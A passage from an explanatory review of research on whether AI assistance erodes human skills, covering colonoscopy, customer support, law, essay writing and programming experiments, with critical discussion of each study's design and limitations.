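Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that followed doctors for longer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more. Experienced doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and inexperienced doctors between 100 and 1,000.

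| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had access to it. Afterwards, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The apparent lasting gain for the inexperienced doctors almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors.

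This result does not rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the range of plausible values includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is not much smaller than the fall in the Polish study. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage. Inexperienced doctors also improve with practice, and this improvement could have hidden some harm caused by the AI.

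Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the decline might disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result looks more like a lapse of attention than a lost skill. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, though doctors' skills may have changed for other reasons over that time.

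### Customer-support agents during outages

Evidence from workplaces suggests that people learn from using generative AI, at least when they are beginners. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least skilled and least experienced gained about twice as much. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

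The assistant sometimes failed without warning, which let the researchers observe agents working without it. During these outages, agents still resolved issues faster than they had before the company introduced AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the study, notes that the lasting gains were largest among agents who had used the assistant for longer and followed its suggestions more closely. Under the simplest version of the argument from disuse, these agents should have struggled most.

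One explanation is that the assistant passed on good practice. Its developers had trained it on the work of top performers, so a new agent saw what an expert might write and could reuse it later. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) suggests that agents also learned from feedback, because they could revise a suggestion, see how the customer reacted and apply that to the next case. By contrast, a box around a suspected growth shows a doctor where to look but may teach less about how to find the next one. This might explain why the inexperienced Norwegian doctors kept little of their gain, but no study has tested the comparison directly.

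As Tsipursky points out, the evidence comes from one type of work at one firm, and outages are no substitute for a long-term randomised test. Agents who followed the suggestions closely may also have been the keenest to learn. Resolving issues quickly depends only partly on critical thinking. Most importantly, new agents had little skill to lose, so their progress doesn't rule out a decline among veterans, whose unaided ability matters most for assessing skill loss.

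A study of accountants comes closer to that question, although it too concerned software that was not AI. Lenharo reports that Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a group who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. These were knowledge workers, and their gap in practice was far longer than the three months in Poland. The case makes skill loss credible for work that software takes over completely. It is weaker evidence about an analyst who edits a chatbot's drafts every week, because that analyst still practises part of the job.

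### Who chooses to use AI

People who find analysis difficult have more reason to delegate it to AI. Heavy users of AI could therefore show weaker thinking in a survey even if AI had not weakened anyone's thinking.

Suppose a firm has 100 analysts whose abilities never change. Without AI, half would score 40 on a reasoning test and half would score 60. If 35 of the weaker analysts and 15 of the stronger ones use a chatbot every day, the daily users will average 46 and the others 54. A researcher who tested everyone once would find an eight-point gap and might wrongly conclude that the chatbot caused it.

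A confounder, a third factor that affects both AI use and test scores, can produce a similar gap. In Gerlich's sample, younger people used AI more and rated their critical thinking lower, but they also had less experience. Adjusting for age and education helps only as far as those measures capture the real differences between people. Selection can also hide a real loss. If the best analysts adopt AI first, their scores may fall but remain higher than their colleagues'.

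A one-off survey cannot separate these possibilities from skill loss, even if it tests ability instead of relying on self-ratings. The Polish study largely avoids the problem of people choosing whether to use AI, because the date determined whether the AI was on and the same doctors worked in both periods. But other changes that winter could also have caused the drop in detection. Observing similar clinics without AI over the same months would have shown how much detection fell anyway. The Norwegian study also lacked a group that never used AI, but it added a test after AI use ended, which can distinguish a lasting loss from a temporary one. Researchers can use outages to study how people work when AI is unexpectedly unavailable, if they know how well those people worked before they had it.

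Randomly assigning access to AI avoids the bias that arises when workers choose whether to use it. In 2025 Autor registered *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, a trial that gave some lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months while others worked as usual. Riva and colleagues report that 133 lawyers took part and that AI improved the drafts of junior lawyers the most. When the lawyers later had to correct patent drafts without AI, senior lawyers who had used the tool had an advantage, but the juniors showed no average gain. Three months may be too short for an established skill to fade, but the task was well chosen, because correcting drafts is much of the work left to a lawyer who uses AI to write them.

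## Experiments that compare work with and without AI

In one experiment, patent lawyers used AI for three months before doing a task without it. Most experiments on generative AI are much shorter, often testing people minutes after they stop using it. The most famous one also recorded brain activity.

In the four-month study *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people, mostly university students, into three groups. For three sessions, one group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tool. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without it and the no-tool writers used it.

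Participants wrote while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brains' electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Kosmyna and colleagues measured connectivity, a statistical link between the signals at two electrodes, separately for slower and faster rhythms, called bands, such as alpha and beta. Connectivity does not measure how well someone is thinking or how much they will remember, and a low value is not a sign of damage. Brain activity should also differ between a person composing a sentence and a person reading a chatbot's paragraph, because they are doing different tasks.

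Writers who used no tool had the strongest and most widespread brain connectivity, followed by the search-engine users and then the ChatGPT users. ChatGPT users also struggled to quote their own essays and felt the least ownership of them. In the fourth session, people who had switched from ChatGPT to writing without tools showed reduced alpha and beta connectivity. Kosmyna and colleagues called this kind of later harm *cognitive debt* because it follows from effort the writer saved earlier.

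The results of the first three sessions fit the claim that using AI reduces effort. Participants' difficulty quoting their own writing is only narrow evidence that they learned less, since people can hardly remember composing a sentence they pasted. Their sense of how much of the writing was their own may have been accurate.

### Did the fourth session show a debt?

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Commentary on Kosmyna, N., Hauptmann, E., Yuan, Y. T., Situ, J*, welcomed the research but thought its conclusions went too far. They calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna and colleagues had a third as many, and ran up to 1,000 analyses on pairs of electrodes. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests would give about 50 false positives if the tools made no difference. Statistical corrections can account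 for this, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell from the paper how consistently Kosmyna and colleagues had applied one.

In the study, a "significant connection" was a link that was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. In the beta band, ChatGPT users had more of these connections than people who wrote without tools.

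Some of the paper's results contradict each other. It reports in one place that people who had lost ChatGPT quoted their fourth essays more accurately than people who had gained it, and in another that they quoted less accurately. The contradiction matters because recall is the main evidence from the fourth session that does not depend on EEG. The quoting result from the earlier sessions is clearer, but Stanković and colleagues point out that search-engine users quoted as well as people with no tool, so relying on a tool did not by itself make people worse at quoting.

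Practice could explain much of the fourth session's results. The former ChatGPT users may have shown weaker connectivity because they had not yet written an essay unaided in the study, whereas the no-tool writers had written three. Participants were also returning to essay questions they had seen before, so those who gained ChatGPT may have remembered more because they had already written about the topic themselves. To separate these effects from the effect of switching tools, the study needed groups that returned to a familiar question with the same tool as before.

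Even a real difference would not show that the ChatGPT users had lost skill, because measuring a loss requires a record of how well they wrote before the study.

### Developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested learning more directly. They recruited 52 people who program regularly, most of them professional or freelance developers, and gave them two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could consult a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, what pieces of code did and what was wrong with them.

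The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports an average of 67% for the group without AI, although the paper's gap of 4.15 points out of 27 implies about 65%. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a developer most needs when supervising AI. People working without the chatbot had run into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

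AI did not make people significantly faster, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the chatbot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
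| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Participants who asked the chatbot for explanations did about as well as those who had no AI. But these groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those curious enough to ask why the code worked might have scored well anyway.

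The experiment shows that workers learned less with AI. It cannot show that they lost skills, because none of them knew the library beforehand. It does show how never-skilling could begin, since a developer can finish a task without learning to spot errors in the result.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans, recruited online without selecting for workers or students. In each experiment, some participants solved a series of problems with a chatbot that had the answers ready. They then lost access to it without warning and were given three more problems to solve alone. The others worked without AI throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

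The table shows results on the last three problems, which nobody had AI for.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, they screened people with a test before anyone could use the chatbot, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

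Part of the remaining gap is probably reduced learning from missed practice. People without AI had worked through eleven similar problems and had seen the right answer whenever they made a mistake, whereas 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers. The skipping suggests that some people also tried less hard, perhaps because, as Liu and colleagues propose, quick answers make unaided work feel slow. This goes slightly beyond the usual definition of reduced effort, because the drop carried over to work done without AI.

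In the second experiment, participants who used the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who used it for hints solved 76%. Participants who had access but ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% for those who never had it. Ignoring the chatbot is unlikely to have made people better at fractions, so those who ignored it were probably more capable or determined to begin with. Similar differences between participants could explain some of the gap between those who used it for hints and those who used it for answers.

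Some participants may also have broken the rules. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use AI on the final problems but relied on their honesty. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, which used a different task, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a recruitment site that allowed screen recording.

None of these results shows that participants lost skills. Fifteen minutes is too short for adults to forget how to add fractions, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasted until the next day.

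Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with school pupils, comparing a tool that gives answers with one that tutors. According to Liu and colleagues, pupils who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version designed as a tutor partly prevented this.

People can also learn more with less effort. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They worked less hard while practising, yet later wrote better letters unaided than people who had practised with web search or feedback from human editors. The customer-support agents may have learned from their assistant in the same way.

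### Understanding one's own AI-written code

Programmers, like analysts, have to answer questions about the work they submit, even when a chatbot drafted it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers understood code they had produced with AI. Each participant wrote one short piece of code alone and another with a chatbot, then read the description of a third task without writing any code for it. The experimenter then planted errors in both pieces, and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

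Participants found 89% of the errors in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had produced with the chatbot and 67% in code they had never seen. They were quickest with their own code, at an estimated 33 seconds per error, compared with 42 for AI-assisted code and 87 for unseen code. So working with the chatbot gave them some understanding of the code, though less than writing it themselves. Because each person was tested on all three kinds of code, differences in ability between people cannot explain the result.

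Participants learned less with the chatbot, but it cut average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, and checking the AI-assisted code took only half a minute longer. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the errors that people missed. The tasks were also tiny, and some participants expected their understanding to fall further behind in larger programs.

Memory of the code explained part of the difference. Participants said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Those who copied most from the chatbot and also pasted most of the task description into it took the longest to find errors.

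AI agents may widen the gap, since they leave the user with even less to do. Oertel and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Those who used an agent did much worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. But Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment with 21 participants that found no major difference in understanding between people who worked with AI and those who worked without it.

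### Making people think first

If the harm comes from handing over the thinking to AI, a tool could require users to do some thinking before it helps. Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft Research had 297 knowledge workers write two business briefs with a chatbot. For the first brief, about half had to state their aim and intended reader, then choose how to break down the task, before the AI wrote a draft.

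An AI judge scored their briefs 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale. But they took 28 minutes instead of 16, reported more mental strain and rated the AI as less helpful. On the second brief, with an ordinary chatbot, they took no longer than the others and still scored 0.07 points higher. They also gave the chatbot clearer instructions, which suggests they had learned something about directing it.

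Three days later, 65% of them could say what their first brief had been about, compared with 46% of the ordinary chatbot users. Only 159 people answered this follow-up, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The experiment also had no group writing without AI, so it can't show whether using AI made people forget, and people may forget paid online tasks quickly anyway. The second brief provides better evidence of low effort, because about 40% of participants pasted in the task's wording as a prompt, despite the offer of a bonus for the best work.

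Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tried a stricter rule with 398 people recruited online, nearly all of them graduates. Participants wrote an essay about the four-day working week. In one group, the AI would discuss the subject but not write text until the participant's own draft contained a position and a supporting claim. All participants then judged, without AI, whether eight passages about the same sources were sound.

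| | Ordinary chatbot | Drafting locked at first |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing | 23 min | 28 min |
| Time judging passages | 22 min | 17 min |
| Total time | 45 min | 45 min |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% |

The lock made people put more effort into the essay without lengthening the session, but it did not make them significantly better at judging the passages. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, including people who had written without AI, so writing one essay with AI did not detectably harm this kind of judgement. However, participants could consult the sources while judging, which may have made up for anything they had failed to learn while writing.

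Su and colleagues also tested delay alone, giving another group access to drafting after a similar wait, whatever they had written by then. This group judged the passages more slowly than the people who had to earn access, but about as accurately. The comparison is imperfect because the group was recruited later and a timer fault kept drafting locked for 14 of its 94 members. Su and colleagues also report a 2026 study by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to AI helped critical thinking when people were short of time but could harm it when they had enough. A fixed delay could therefore worsen the critical thinking of an analyst with a report due in half an hour.

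Other remedies target overreliance. Shaw and Nave (2026), cited in Alam's *PAUSE* (2026), distinguish cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates a task but keeps reasoning, from "cognitive surrender", in which the person adopts the AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested ways to prevent such uncritical acceptance in an experiment with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Three groups had to answer questions about the plan before they could review the draft, and a fourth got no questions. Asking people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to their mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, and combining the two brought no further benefit.

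Participants nevertheless thought the what-if question was more helpful. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) found a similar mismatch among 85 participants at European universities. With an ordinary chatbot, participants felt they understood the material well but learned the least. They learned the most with a version that gave guided hints. A firm that chooses AI tools based on staff preferences could easily end up with the ones that teach staff the least.
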